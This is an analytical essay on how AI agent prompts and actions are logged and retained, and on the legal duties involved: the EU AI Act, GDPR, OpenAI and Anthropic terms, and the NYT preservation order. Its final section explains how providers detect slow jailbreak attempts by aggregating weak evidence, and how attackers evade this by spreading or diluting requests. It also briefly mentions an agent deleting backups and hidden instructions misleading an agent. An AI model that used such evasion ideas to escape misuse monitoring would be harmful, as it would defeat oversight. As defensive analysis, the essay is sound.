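A client that keeps the default settings records little. Amazon Bedrock does not log content or calls to AWS-run agents until the client turns those logs on. OpenTelemetry records nothing until a developer installs it, and even then its defaults leave out the content and the list of tools available to the agent. The list is left out because it can be long, but an investigator might want it to check whether the agent had a safer option.

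With both sets of defaults, the investigator of the lost backups would learn that an agent called a model twice and ran a tool named "cleanup" in between. The log wouldn't record which folder the script deleted or whether the engineer had asked for the deletion.

A client on Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry can't infer its logging settings from AWS's. A client on any platform can check what its logs record by sending a prompt that contains an invented phrase, having an agent write the same phrase to a file, and then searching every log for it. The test is worth repeating in each region and for each way of reaching the model, because AWS's content log depends on both.

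### How much text there is to store

OpenTelemetry lists storage cost as one reason to leave content out. That cost depends heavily on how the client stores the content. A model doesn't retain earlier calls, so the agent's software typically resends the conversation each time, and a log that keeps every full prompt contains the same text many times over.

Suppose a task takes 40 model calls with an average of 30,000 tokens each, at about 4 bytes a token:

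40 × 30,000 × 4 bytes = 4.8 MB

If each call adds only 2,000 new tokens and the client keeps just those, the task needs much less:

40 × 2,000 × 4 bytes = 320 KB

At 10,000 tasks a day for 30 days, the client stores 1.44 TB in the first case and 96 GB in the second. Even the larger amount fits on one ordinary disk. But services that index and search logs may charge far more than a disk costs, and a long prompt may exceed a monitoring product's size limit for a single record.

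If the log keeps only the new text from each call, an investigator can't tell what the model's prompt contained at a given call unless the log also records each time the agent's software dropped or summarised older text. A conversation that started empty and grew by 2,000 tokens a call would have prompts averaging 41,000 tokens over 40 calls, so an average of 30,000 implies that the software shortens older text. If it had dropped the engineer's instruction "don't touch the backups" before the 35th call, that could be the whole explanation for what the model did at that call.

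Once repeated content is removed, cost is a weak reason for most clients to keep no content, and the sensitivity of the content is a better one.

### Full content, redacted content or metadata alone

A client can keep the full text, remove the sensitive parts or keep only metadata. Each choice determines which questions it can answer later:

| Question after an incident | Full content | Redacted content | Metadata alone |
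|---|---|---|---|
| When did the agent run, and on which model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which tools did it use, and in what order? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the client records tool calls |
| Which folder did the script delete? | Yes, if the arguments or result name it | Usually | No |
| Did the engineer ask for the deletion? | Yes | Usually | No |
| Did hidden instructions in a document mislead the agent? | Often | Only if the passage survived redaction | No |
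| Whose personal data did the agent send out? | Yes, if the data passed through the logged text | Only if someone can reverse the redaction | No |

Redaction works better if the software replaces each sensitive item with a consistent placeholder. When "account 7" stands for the same account number throughout the log, an investigator can see that the agent read the number in one step and emailed it in another. A separate, closely guarded key can turn the placeholder back into the number if the client has to notify the account's owner.

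Redaction software may also delete the password or key whose theft an investigator is trying to prove, or miss private material that doesn't look like a name or number. Rao and colleagues cite a study of chatbot conversations in which tools for detecting personal information mostly missed sensitive content in sexually explicit stories.

Metadata may not be anonymous either. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that the timestamps and details of an agent's activities could help an outsider work out who its user is, even if the agent's identifier reveals nothing about that person.

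For systems in live use, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping sensitive or bulky content in a separate store and putting only a reference to it in the trace. Engineers who watch for slow or failing requests can then use the trace, while only a smaller group can open the content. As of April, OpenTelemetry had not yet settled on a common format for these references, so a client that adopts this design has to document its own.

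This arrangement seems the best default for agents that can change anything important. Chan and colleagues suggest a similar principle for access, that each party should get only as many records, and as much detail, as it needs. A client that can't accept storing full prompts might still keep the arguments of every tool call. These arguments take up little space compared with the conversation, and in the backup case they would identify the folder that the agent told the script to delete.

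## Which party the law requires to keep logs

Keeping a log has so far been voluntary. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, will require logs for some systems, and the provider and the client must each keep the logs they control. The Act doesn't define control, which matters most when a cloud host stores the log. It also appears to leave out most coding agents, so the bank with the stolen key and the company that lost its backups probably wouldn't break it by keeping no logs.

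### Articles 12, 19 and 26

The duties apply to high-risk systems, the Act's category for uses such as ranking job applicants or scoring borrowers.

The European Commission's *Article 12* governs the design of high-risk systems, which must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to spotting dangerous situations or substantial changes to the system, to the provider's monitoring after sale, or to the client's monitoring in use.

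Article 12 doesn't list the data that would achieve this. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends that a company start from its risk assessment, list the situations that could cause harm, decide which event would reveal each one, and ask its developers whether existing logs capture those events. The German data-protection blog datenschutz notizen gives the example of a hiring system that starts rejecting applicants from one area. A log of each applicant's area and result could reveal the pattern without including any CV text, so Article 12 doesn't necessarily require logging full content.

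Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs that its system generates automatically, "to the extent such logs are under their control". The European Commission's *Article 26* places the same duty on the client in paragraph 6. Each must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The 30 days for which Anthropic or AWS stores some prompts would be well below that minimum.

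Both articles make an exception where other EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. The appliedAI Institute says that a company facing two different periods must apply the longer one. But "at least six months" already allows longer storage, so the exception adds something only if another law can sometimes require earlier deletion.

### The list in Article 12(3)

Article 12(3) contains a more detailed list that does not bind every high-risk system, though readers often think it does. The summary in *Article 12*, a page on the unofficial website artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives that impression. It says a system should also record when it was used, which database it checked, which data matched and who verified the results.

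The official text limits the four items to systems in point 1(a) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) explains that this point covers remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in camera footage with a watch list. An investigator of such a system would want to know which list the software searched and who confirmed the match. An agent that ranks job applicants has no such database. A company that followed the misreading could try to record all four items and still miss the pattern of rejections that Article 12(2) is meant to expose.

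### What "under their control" could mean

Control of a log could mean possession of the disks it is stored on, the power to prevent its deletion, or a contractual right to demand a copy. The power to prevent deletion seems the best reading, because it makes little sense to require a company to keep a log that it can't stop others from deleting. The duties don't apply yet, so courts have had little chance to rule on the question.

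Suppose a software firm rents a frontier model, builds an agent that ranks job applicants and sells it to a retailer. The Act treats the software firm as the provider because it sells the agent, a high-risk system, under its own name. The company that trained the model is the firm's supplier, and having its model inside the product does not by itself make it subject to Article 19.

| Where the log is | Who can prevent its deletion | Who must keep it, on this reading |
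|---|---|---|
| On the software firm's servers | The firm, and the retailer if it controls the retention setting | The firm, and possibly the retailer too |
| On the retailer's servers | The retailer | The retailer |
| At a cloud host, in the retailer's account | The retailer, through its settings and keys | The retailer |
| At a cloud host, in storage that only the host manages | The host | Possibly no one |

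If the software firm hosts the agent, it can't promise the retailer that it will delete everything immediately, because a contract doesn't override Article 19. The model's developer can still offer the software firm zero data retention, but the firm then has to record the requests and answers itself if it needs them to meet Article 12.

If the retailer hosts the agent, it must keep the log, even though it is probably the company that knows least about how the agent works. The Act partly makes up for this by requiring the provider to describe how the client can collect, store and interpret the logs, as datenschutz notizen explains.

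A cloud host that only rents out computing is neither the provider nor the client, so Articles 19 and 26 don't mention it. This matters little when the log is in the retailer's own account, because the retailer decides how long to keep it. But AWS manages its copies of Fable prompts itself, and they may not count as logs that the ranking agent "automatically generated", since AWS makes them to detect misuse of the model, so the retailer would be unwise to rely on them.

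The software firm has a legal means of getting what it needs from a host. Under Article 25(4), as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models, tools and services must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. The regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also lets authorities fine companies that breach this duty. But Article 25(4) covers only agreements with the provider, so a retailer that rents its own cloud space has no equivalent right against the host and must negotiate for one.

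### Whether a provider can design the duty away

A provider that never holds its system's logs seems to have nothing to keep under Article 19. It could install the system on the client's servers, or have the system write its log directly into the client's cloud account and keep no key. The text appears to allow this, and there is a reasonable case for it, because the client must then keep the log under Article 26(6) and fewer outsiders hold applicants' data.

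The provider still has to build the recording function and explain it. Article 72 also requires the provider to monitor the system after sale. The appliedAI Institute describes this as systematically collecting, documenting and analysing data on the system's performance. A provider without logs has to get that data elsewhere, most obviously through a contract requiring clients to send it statistics and error reports. The client must also tell the provider about serious incidents.

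These duties keep the provider informed, but they don't guarantee that it could reconstruct a particular case. The provider might learn from monthly statistics that the ranking agent rejects too many applicants from one town, but it would need the client's log to find out why the agent rejected one person in March.

The law is harder to apply when nobody generates a log. Articles 19 and 26(6) cover only logs that exist, and Article 12 requires a system to "technically allow" recording. A provider could argue that a function the client has to turn on, like Amazon Bedrock's content log, meets that requirement. If the retailer left it off, neither company would have a log to keep.

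The argument is weak, though, because Article 12 calls for automatic recording over the system's lifetime, which is hard to reconcile with a function that is off by default. Article 26 also requires clients to follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system, so a client that ignored an instruction to turn on recording would break the Act. A provider could avoid the question by shipping the system with recording on.

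The Commission may settle some of this in the guidelines that the European Union's 2026 amendments direct it to issue on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26. Article 19 isn't on that list, but if the guidelines explain what "control" means for clients under Article 26, the same meaning would presumably apply to providers, since both articles use the same phrase.

### Clients that become providers

A client can also take on the provider's duties without intending to. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) gives the example of an organisation that creates its own agent to sift CVs. If the retailer built its ranking agent from a general-purpose assistant instead of buying one, it would be both provider and client, and it would have to keep every log it controlled in either role.

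The assistant's original supplier must then provide technical documentation, information about known failures and some technical access. But under the 2026 amendments, the supplier is exempt from all of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A retailer that builds the agent anyway could have all of the provider's duties and little help in meeting them.

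### When the duties start

The European Union has postponed the rules for the uses in Annex III, which include hiring, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, the date is now August 2, 2028. The wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 has not changed.

A system already on the market before its compliance date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The software firm could therefore start selling its ranking agent in November 2027 and have no duty to log. It might soon lose the exemption, because developers replace their models every few months and a new model could count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

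The Commission must add logging requirements to the EU's separate rules for machinery. These requirements must apply by August 2, 2028, and reflect the provider's duty in Article 19. The instruction doesn't mention Article 26, so a factory that uses an AI-controlled machine may have no matching duty to keep the machine's logs.

### Systems outside the high-risk rules

A system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, certain regulated products that need an outside safety assessment. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose is one of the uses in Annex III, with an exception for some systems that pose no significant risk. Articles 12, 19 and 26 impose no logging duty for other systems.

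Annex III doesn't list programming as a use, and the category depends on a system's intended purpose. A coding agent that its provider presents only as a programming tool is therefore probably outside the rules, even though it can delete a company's backups.

The law is less clear about assistants that companies sell for every kind of office work. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) propose that a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the advertising promoted them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption against broadly marketed systems and notes that many providers explicitly mention recruitment and human resources in their marketing.

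If that reading holds, it would affect the dispute over zero data retention. A provider that runs a general office assistant on its own servers would have to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, so neither immediate deletion nor 30-day storage would comply. The provider could respond by excluding hiring and similar uses throughout its materials, or by moving the log to the client. The proposal has limited weight for now, because it is a draft on which the European Commission took comments until July 23, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

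A client's use of a coding agent can also make it high-risk. If the bank set up its agent to rate programmers' performance, that would be performance management, which Data Protection Report gives as another example of a high-risk purpose. The agent would still be high-risk if a manager approved each rating, because human involvement doesn't affect the classification.

### The logging standard

Companies that want more detail than Article 12 can look to ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for logging in AI systems. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists it as a final draft. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, dates the international text 2026 but still labels the European version a final draft. An earlier listing, iTeh's *Artificial intelligence*, gives June 14, 2027 as the European publication date, which would leave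 companies less than six months before the rules on hiring systems apply.

VDE's clause-by-clause account of the 2025 draft suggests that the draft would fill some gaps in OpenTelemetry's format. The draft calls for records of human intervention as well as routine operation and automated checks. When something fails, the log should show the failed operation, any retries, the fallback and the recovery steps, so an investigator would learn more about a crashed script than its error type.

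However, the draft offers only a sample data structure that companies can adapt, not a fixed format, so two companies could both follow it and still produce logs that are hard to combine. It also lets each organisation set its own rules on who may read, write or delete a log, so it is unlikely to settle who controls one.

The standard may gain legal weight indirectly, because a European draft, EN 18229-1, refers to it and the EU intends to harmonise that draft under the Act. Companies that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

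### Record-keeping in finance and health

Some firms already have to keep records of what their AI systems do, because older rules cover the activity whether a person or a program carries it out. The EU's Markets in Financial Instruments Directive requires investment firms to keep electronic communications about client orders for five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks. If a broker's AI assistant takes orders by chat, the broker must keep those chats for the same period.

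Article 26(6) requires financial institutions to keep their AI logs as part of the documentation they must already keep under financial-services law. It doesn't set a single retention period for those logs, so a bank has to work out which financial rule covers each log before it can set a deletion date. A rule on communications about clients' orders, for example, wouldn't cover a log of credit scores.

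In the United States, the security rule under the health-privacy law HIPAA requires hospitals to have a way to record activity in systems that contain electronic patient information. It also requires them to keep certain documentation for six years, but doesn't clearly state whether that includes activity logs. A hospital that lets an agent open patient files therefore needs to record the agent's activity and decide whether to keep the record for six years.

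## Setting retention periods and the role of consent

The AI Act and some older laws set a minimum time for keeping certain logs. Contracts and data-protection law more often set a maximum, so a client has to choose a period that satisfies both. Consent is of limited help in setting this period, partly because many of the people whose data is in a log never gave it.

### OpenAI's terms for business clients

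OpenAI's API terms distinguish two kinds of stored data. Abuse-monitoring logs are the records OpenAI uses to enforce its policies, and they may include prompts, responses and classifier results. Application state is the data a feature has to store to work, such as a file that a client uploads once and refers to for weeks.

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. It may keep them longer if the law requires it, or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or someone else from harm. A client therefore can't promise its own customers that OpenAI will delete all of these logs within 30 days.

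Clients can apply for terms that keep their content out of these logs, and OpenAI can impose other terms on clients who have them:

| Arrangement | Content OpenAI keeps to detect misuse | Who chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Prompts and responses, for up to 30 days | Nobody; it applies automatically |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | None, except suspected child abuse images | Client, with OpenAI's approval |
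| Zero data retention (ZDR) | None, except suspected child abuse images | Client, with OpenAI's approval |
| Private Retention | Flagged content and a sample of requests, encrypted; staff may read it only if the law requires | OpenAI, for particular clients and models |
| Safety Retention | Content that classifiers flag, which staff may read | OpenAI, for particular clients and models |

OpenAI also offers ZDR with Private Safety Processing, its automated monitoring of content in storage that the client controls.

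Modified Abuse Monitoring and ZDR look identical in the table because they differ only in application state. The Responses API, one of OpenAI's main interfaces for requesting answers, stores each response for at least 30 days unless the client switches storage off. This default still applies under Modified Abuse Monitoring, so if a developer forgets to change it, OpenAI keeps the firm's text as application state even though it excludes that text from its abuse monitoring logs. Under ZDR, OpenAI treats storage as off whatever the request specifies.

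Some features store data even for a ZDR client. OpenAI keeps uploaded files, saved conversations, batches and searchable document collections until the client deletes them. Its older Assistants feature keeps data indefinitely unless someone deletes it, and deletion then takes another 30 days. If an agent sends data to another company's tool server, that company's retention policy applies. A single project can also opt out of the organisation's ZDR setting and return to default retention. A client that relies on ZDR would do well to block the features that store data in its own software and check each project's setting.

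European clients may also need one of these arrangements to keep their content in Europe. OpenAI will store a client's content there only if the client has ZDR, Modified Abuse Monitoring, Private Retention or Safety Retention. It doesn't promise to store metadata there.

Safety Retention lets OpenAI withdraw ZDR from a client for particular models if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". Anthropic's 30-day rule covers most business users of its most capable models. OpenAI's approach stores less text from innocent clients, but retention starts only after something has drawn attention to a client, and by then the earlier requests are gone. OpenAI also gives written notice first, so a dishonest client would learn that its requests were about to become readable.

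### What a client takes on when it opts out

OpenAI's exception for suspected child sexual abuse material mentions only the image, so OpenAI may not preserve the conversation around it.

The client has to handle almost everything else. Clients who enable Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR are responsible for their users' compliance with OpenAI's policies and for any moderation and reporting that the law requires. If a company runs a homework chatbot under ZDR and a pupil uses it to draft threats against a classmate, OpenAI's classifiers might flag the request, but OpenAI would have no stored text to examine. The company would have to notice the threat, identify the pupil and decide whether it must tell anyone. It could hardly do that without its own log, so a client that gives up the provider's log usually needs to keep a better one itself.

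### Consumer terms

For consumers, by contrast, OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), which doesn't cover the API, says that OpenAI keeps ordinary ChatGPT conversations by default until the user deletes them, then removes them within 30 days. OpenAI deletes Temporary Chat conversations automatically within 30 days.

Deletion has exceptions here too. If OpenAI bans an account or some of its content for breaking the rules, it may keep the data longer, and the policy gives no upper limit. If the user allowed training, OpenAI may already have made a copy that it no longer links to the account, and deletion does not remove that copy.

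When Anthropic changed its consumer terms in August 2025, users who allowed training on their chats also accepted storage for up to five years, while those who refused kept the existing 30-day period. A user's choice about training therefore also determines how long an investigator might be able to find the chats.

OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that, among its workplace products, each ChatGPT Team user controlled whether their conversations were kept, while administrators set the retention period for ChatGPT Enterprise. Whether a firm could recover an employee's chats after an incident might therefore have depended on which subscription it had.

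### Three kinds of consent

When a bank accepts 30-day storage in its contract with a provider, the contract binds the bank and the provider, but it doesn't provide consent from the customers named in the bank's prompts. The bank needs its own legal ground for sending their data, and most of those customers will never know that a model processed it.

An end user's consent is permission for a particular use of their data. It is most meaningful when the user can refuse and still use the product. OpenAI, for example, asks European users of its free and cheapest plans for consent to personalised advertising. For training, however, OpenAI gives "legitimate interests" as its legal basis, so the ChatGPT training setting is legally a way to opt out of something OpenAI believes it may do without asking.

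Employees have the least freedom to refuse logging. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, consent is valid only if people give it freely and can withdraw it as easily as they gave it. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national privacy authorities, considers employees' consent unlikely to be freely given, because they may face consequences for refusing. A signed monitoring form is therefore a weak legal basis for logging employees' prompts.

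The employer usually needs a legal basis other than consent, and it must also tell employees what it records, why, and for how long. National employment law may add conditions. In Germany, for example, works councils have a say over technical systems that can monitor staff. The provider's privacy policy does not replace the employer's notice, although OpenAI does warn in its policy that administrators of a business account can read its users' content, and that OpenAI may tell an employer when someone opens an account with a work email address.

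### Why security logs seldom depend on consent

If security logging required consent, the log would lack the records an investigator needs most. The thief who copied the bank's key would probably have refused consent, and a dishonest employee could withdraw it before copying the customer database.

The GDPR allows a company to process personal data without consent if EU or national law requires it. It also allows processing that is necessary for a legitimate interest, unless the interests or rights of the people concerned outweigh that interest. The regulation's preamble counts network and information security as a legitimate interest, to the extent that the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. When OpenAI processes data in Europe to prevent fraud and misuse, which includes monitoring what users write, it relies on a legal obligation where it has one and on legitimate interests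 otherwise.

One can object that the company itself decides whether its interest outweighs its users' privacy, and few users ever see the reasoning. Users can object to the processing, but the company may continue if it has compelling grounds. The necessity test gives them more protection, because the company must consider less intrusive options. If a bank can spot a stolen key from times and network addresses, it can't easily justify storing every prompt for that purpose alone. It would need another reason, such as finding out what the thief asked for.

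### How data-protection law limits a log

Purpose limitation means that a company must collect data for a stated purpose and may not reuse it for an incompatible one. Managers could also use the bank's log of prompts to see which programmers ask the most basic questions. If the bank kept the log to catch intruders, using it to decide whom to dismiss would be a new and probably incompatible purpose. The bank can make such reuse less likely by giving access to the security team but not to line managers.

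Storage limitation means a company may keep data in identifiable form only as long as its purpose requires. The GDPR doesn't set a number of days, so a client has to choose one, and it can sensibly start from how long a problem could go unnoticed. If the bank discovers stolen keys mainly from its monthly cloud bill, a theft on day 1 might come to light on day 35, when the thief's first prompts would already be gone from a 30-day log. On that basis, the bank could reasonably defend keeping content for 90 days and perhaps metadata, which reveals less, for a year. The possibility that the data might be useful one day would not justify keeping either forever. When the bank finds an incident, it can copy the relevant records into a case file with its own deletion date and delete the rest on schedule.

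A person can demand that a company erase their data in certain cases, for example when the company no longer needs it or the person has successfully objected to its use. This right does not apply where EU or national law requires the company to keep the data, or where someone needs it for a legal claim.

Finding the data may be the larger problem, because one customer's name can appear in dozens of logged prompts when an agent resends earlier text. If the client replaced names with consistent placeholders when it wrote the log, it can delete the entry that links "account 7" to the customer and keep the sequence of events. The surrounding text may still identify the person, so this doesn't always count as erasure. The client should also keep a short record of the request, as OpenAI does, to show that it complied.

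### The 2025 preservation order

A court can override both a company's deletion schedule and its promises to users. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build ChatGPT. The Times and other publishers that joined the litigation wanted past ChatGPT conversations, which could show how often the model reproduced their articles. OpenAI was deleting some of those conversations, often at users' request.

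In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep everything and asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and "numerous privacy laws and regulations". OpenAI had not committed to keeping the data voluntarily, and on May 13 Judge Wang ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang, 2025). The order applied even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it on June 26, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations*.

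OpenAI told its users which products the order affected:

| Affected | Exempt |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu |
| API without ZDR | API requests under ZDR |

ZDR clients were exempt from the preservation order because OpenAI had stored nothing that it could preserve. Enterprise clients were also exempt, even though OpenAI stores their conversations for as long as the client's administrators choose. In a later motion, News Plaintiffs (2026) reported that OpenAI claimed to lack "possession, custody, or control" of the Enterprise logs. If that is why the court left them out, a client's power to set the retention period can matter more than who stores the data.

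Under the order, ordinary API clients that had told their own customers their text would be deleted after 30 days could no longer keep that promise, even though they had no part in the lawsuit. A more careful firm would have promised deletion "unless the law requires otherwise", as OpenAI's own terms do.

Keeping European users' chats raised a further problem, because the GDPR's exception for legal obligations covers only obligations under EU or member-state law, not an American court order. OpenAI might have relied on the exception for legal claims, but it's doubtful that this would justify keeping the deleted chats of millions of people who weren't involved in the lawsuit. Asked whether the order broke the GDPR, OpenAI said only that it had to follow the law and was challenging the order.

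OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, October 9, 2025) let OpenAI delete the data it had preserved from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI had to keep the rest of the preserved data. It also had to continue preserving the output of accounts linked to dozens of listed web domains, many of them news sites, wherever the requests came from. Later that month, OpenAI said that a small, audited legal and security team could open the remaining data, and that it would not hand the data to the newspapers "at this time".

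### Handing over the logs

Preserving a log and disclosing it are separate steps. In the same case, OpenAI had to disclose 20 million ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, after removing identifying details. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, this sample excluded deleted chats, temporary chats and Enterprise logs. The sample therefore consisted mostly of conversations that users had left in their accounts.

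The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Judge Wang refused, and Judge Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. Jones Walker's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) explains that Judge Stein recognised users' privacy interests as "sincere" but found them sufficiently protected by the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting use of the material. He also noted that users, unlike people whose phones are tapped, had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI. That reasoning would apply to almost any prompt, so it is unlikely to protect users in other cases.

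In March 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text.

The parties still disagree about whether OpenAI obeyed the preservation order. In July 2026, News Plaintiffs asked the court for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI kept deleting conversations after May 13 and, as a result, had to replace over a million of the 20 million selected for the sample. *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesman calling the allegations "blatantly false". *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that the company denied in court that it had violated the order. The figure of over a million is only the plaintiffs' allegation,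 and much of the public copy of their motion is blacked out.

The dispute does show why a company needs to have a way to suspend deletion in place before it receives such an order. Automatic deletion runs until someone stops it, and they may have to stop it separately in each storage system. Clients need a way to suspend deletion too. A client that moves its log from the provider to its own cloud account avoids an order against the provider, but a court can order the client to preserve the log.

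### A deletion request on day 20

Suppose that in January 2028, when the AI Act's rules for hiring systems apply, a French retailer uses the agent that ranks job applicants. The agent sends each CV to a model under ZDR. The retailer stores the agent's log in its own cloud account and must keep the log for at least six months. Twenty days after the agent ranks one applicant, she asks the retailer to delete all her data.

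| Day | At the provider | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model reads the CV; the provider stores no prompt or answer | The log records the ranking |
| 20 | No stored text, unless the agent used a feature that stores data | The request arrives |
| About 50 | Nothing changes | The normal deadline for a reply |
| About 182 | Nothing changes | The six-month minimum ends |

Zero data retention (ZDR) leaves little to look for at the provider, but the retailer still has to check. If the agent uploaded the CV as a file, OpenAI, for example, would keep it until the retailer deleted it. Under a 30-day arrangement, the provider would still have the prompt on day 20 but might delete it on day 30, before the retailer's reply was due. The retailer should ask about the prompt anyway, because the provider may keep a flagged conversation longer.

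For the retailer, the AI Act's six-month rule applies unless data-protection law provides otherwise, and the GDPR's right to erasure doesn't apply where EU law requires a company to keep the data. Read literally, each law could give way to the other. The more sensible reading is that the GDPR doesn't "provide otherwise" here, because it makes an exception for this kind of duty. On that reading, the retailer may refuse to delete the log on day 20.

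The retailer can refuse to delete only the data that the six-month rule requires it to keep. It probably also has the CV in its recruitment database, in a manager's inbox and in traces that engineers copied to fix a fault. The rule doesn't apply to those copies, so the retailer has to delete them unless it has another reason to keep them, such as defending itself against a discrimination claim.

How much of the CV stays in the log depends on what the retailer or its supplier earlier chose to record. If the system logs the whole CV, the duty to keep the log seems to cover all of it. The system could instead log only an applicant number, the score, the model version and the name of the person who checked the result. The retailer would then keep much less about the applicant, which makes her erasure request easier to satisfy, but the log may not show why the agent gave her that score.

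The retailer should tell the applicant by about day 50 what it has deleted, what it is keeping and why, and that she can complain to the privacy authority. Around day 182 it should delete the log entries too, unless it still needs them. If she is preparing a discrimination claim by then, the log could be her best evidence, and the GDPR lets her ask the retailer to keep data it would otherwise delete.

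## Deciding whether the provider needs stored traffic

The retailer's provider had agreed not to store any of the applicant's CV. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has by default refused such arrangements for its most capable models. It argues that some attacks can't be detected unless someone keeps the traffic (the model's prompts and responses). This seems right, but it doesn't follow that Anthropic must keep the traffic itself, or that it needs the full text for 30 days.

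### The rule and its reasons

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced two versions of one underlying model and a rule that every prompt and response for both must be stored for 30 days, on Anthropic's own platform and on every cloud host. Fable 5 is for general use, and if its classifiers detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Mythos 5 has some of those restrictions lifted and is open only to approved partners. Anthropic said the storage rule would also apply to future models of similar ability, and by November it had added versions 5.1 and 5.2 of each model to the list of those covered.

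The rule affected businesses with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) points out that it overrode those agreements, with no way to opt out. Businesses could keep their old terms only by staying on older models. Nothing changed for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored.

Besides cross-request detection, Anthropic wants the stored text to find kinds of attack it hasn't seen before and to identify its classifiers' false alarms.

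Anthropic's test results help explain why it doesn't rely on blocking bad requests one at a time. It paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that makes a model behave as if it had no safeguards. They found none in over 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks that preventing such jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, so it tries to make them take enough time and resources that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. An attacker working slowly makes many failed attempts, and a provider that deletes each one after answering can't connect them.

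Anthropic promised to use the stored data only for safety, but its promise about human access to that data has become vaguer since the launch. The Hacker News user lebovic shared the first version of the company's help article in *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*. Under that version, staff could open a conversation only if it had been flagged for potential serious harm or the client had asked in writing, and reviewers had to use software that prevented copying and exporting. By July, Anthropic gave a flag for "potential harm" as only one example of a reason to open a conversation, and it no longer mentioned the block on copying.

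The help article's exception to deletion also widened, from conversations under investigation to any that an automated system has flagged. Anthropic may still follow the stricter practice, but a client can't use the current article to insist on it. The promise to log every reviewer's access hasn't changed.

### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose the odds that an account belongs to an attacker are 1 to 10,000, and that 12% of attackers' requests and 10% of honest users' requests contain a question about how to avoid setting off a security tool. Such a question is slightly suspicious, because it multiplies the odds that the account belongs to an attacker by 1.2, a figure called the likelihood ratio. These numbers are invented because Anthropic's announcements don't give any.

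If every suspicious request is an independent piece of evidence, the likelihood ratios multiply:

odds of misuse after n suspicious requests = (1 / 10,000) × 1.2ⁿ

The probability of misuse is about 0.01% after one request, 2% after 30, and 85% after 60. Misuse becomes more likely than not at the 51st request. If the provider kept no record of requests after answering them, its estimate would never rise above about 0.01%, however long the attack lasted.

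The result depends heavily on the independence assumption, and on which requests the provider counts together:

| What the provider sees | Probability of misuse |
|---|---|
| 60 independent suspicious requests from one account | 85% |
| 60 suspicious requests in six batches of ten near-copies, with each batch counted once | 0.03% |
| 60 suspicious requests spread evenly over six accounts that nobody has linked | 0.06% for each account |
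| 60 suspicious requests among 440 without the warning sign | 0.03% |

Near-copies of a request add little evidence because they usually have the same cause. An engineer testing her own firm's defences might rephrase one question ten times, and if the first version was innocent, the other nine probably were too. A program that multiplied all ten likelihood ratios would rate her as far more suspicious than she is. But in best-of-N jailbreaking, the repetition itself is evidence of an attack, since few honest users rephrase a forbidden request hundreds of times. Someone has to compare the requests to tell the two cases apart.

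Each request without the warning sign is slight evidence that an account is honest, because 90% of honest users' requests lack the sign, compared with 88% of attackers'. That small difference adds up over 440 requests. An attacker can therefore hide by also sending ordinary requests, and a thief who uses a busy company's key is hidden by the company's own requests.

Multiplying separate ratios can also understate the danger. According to Axios, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. People who defend networks commonly ask each of these questions, but together the questions look more like a plan for an attack, and a program that scored each conversation separately would miss the connection.

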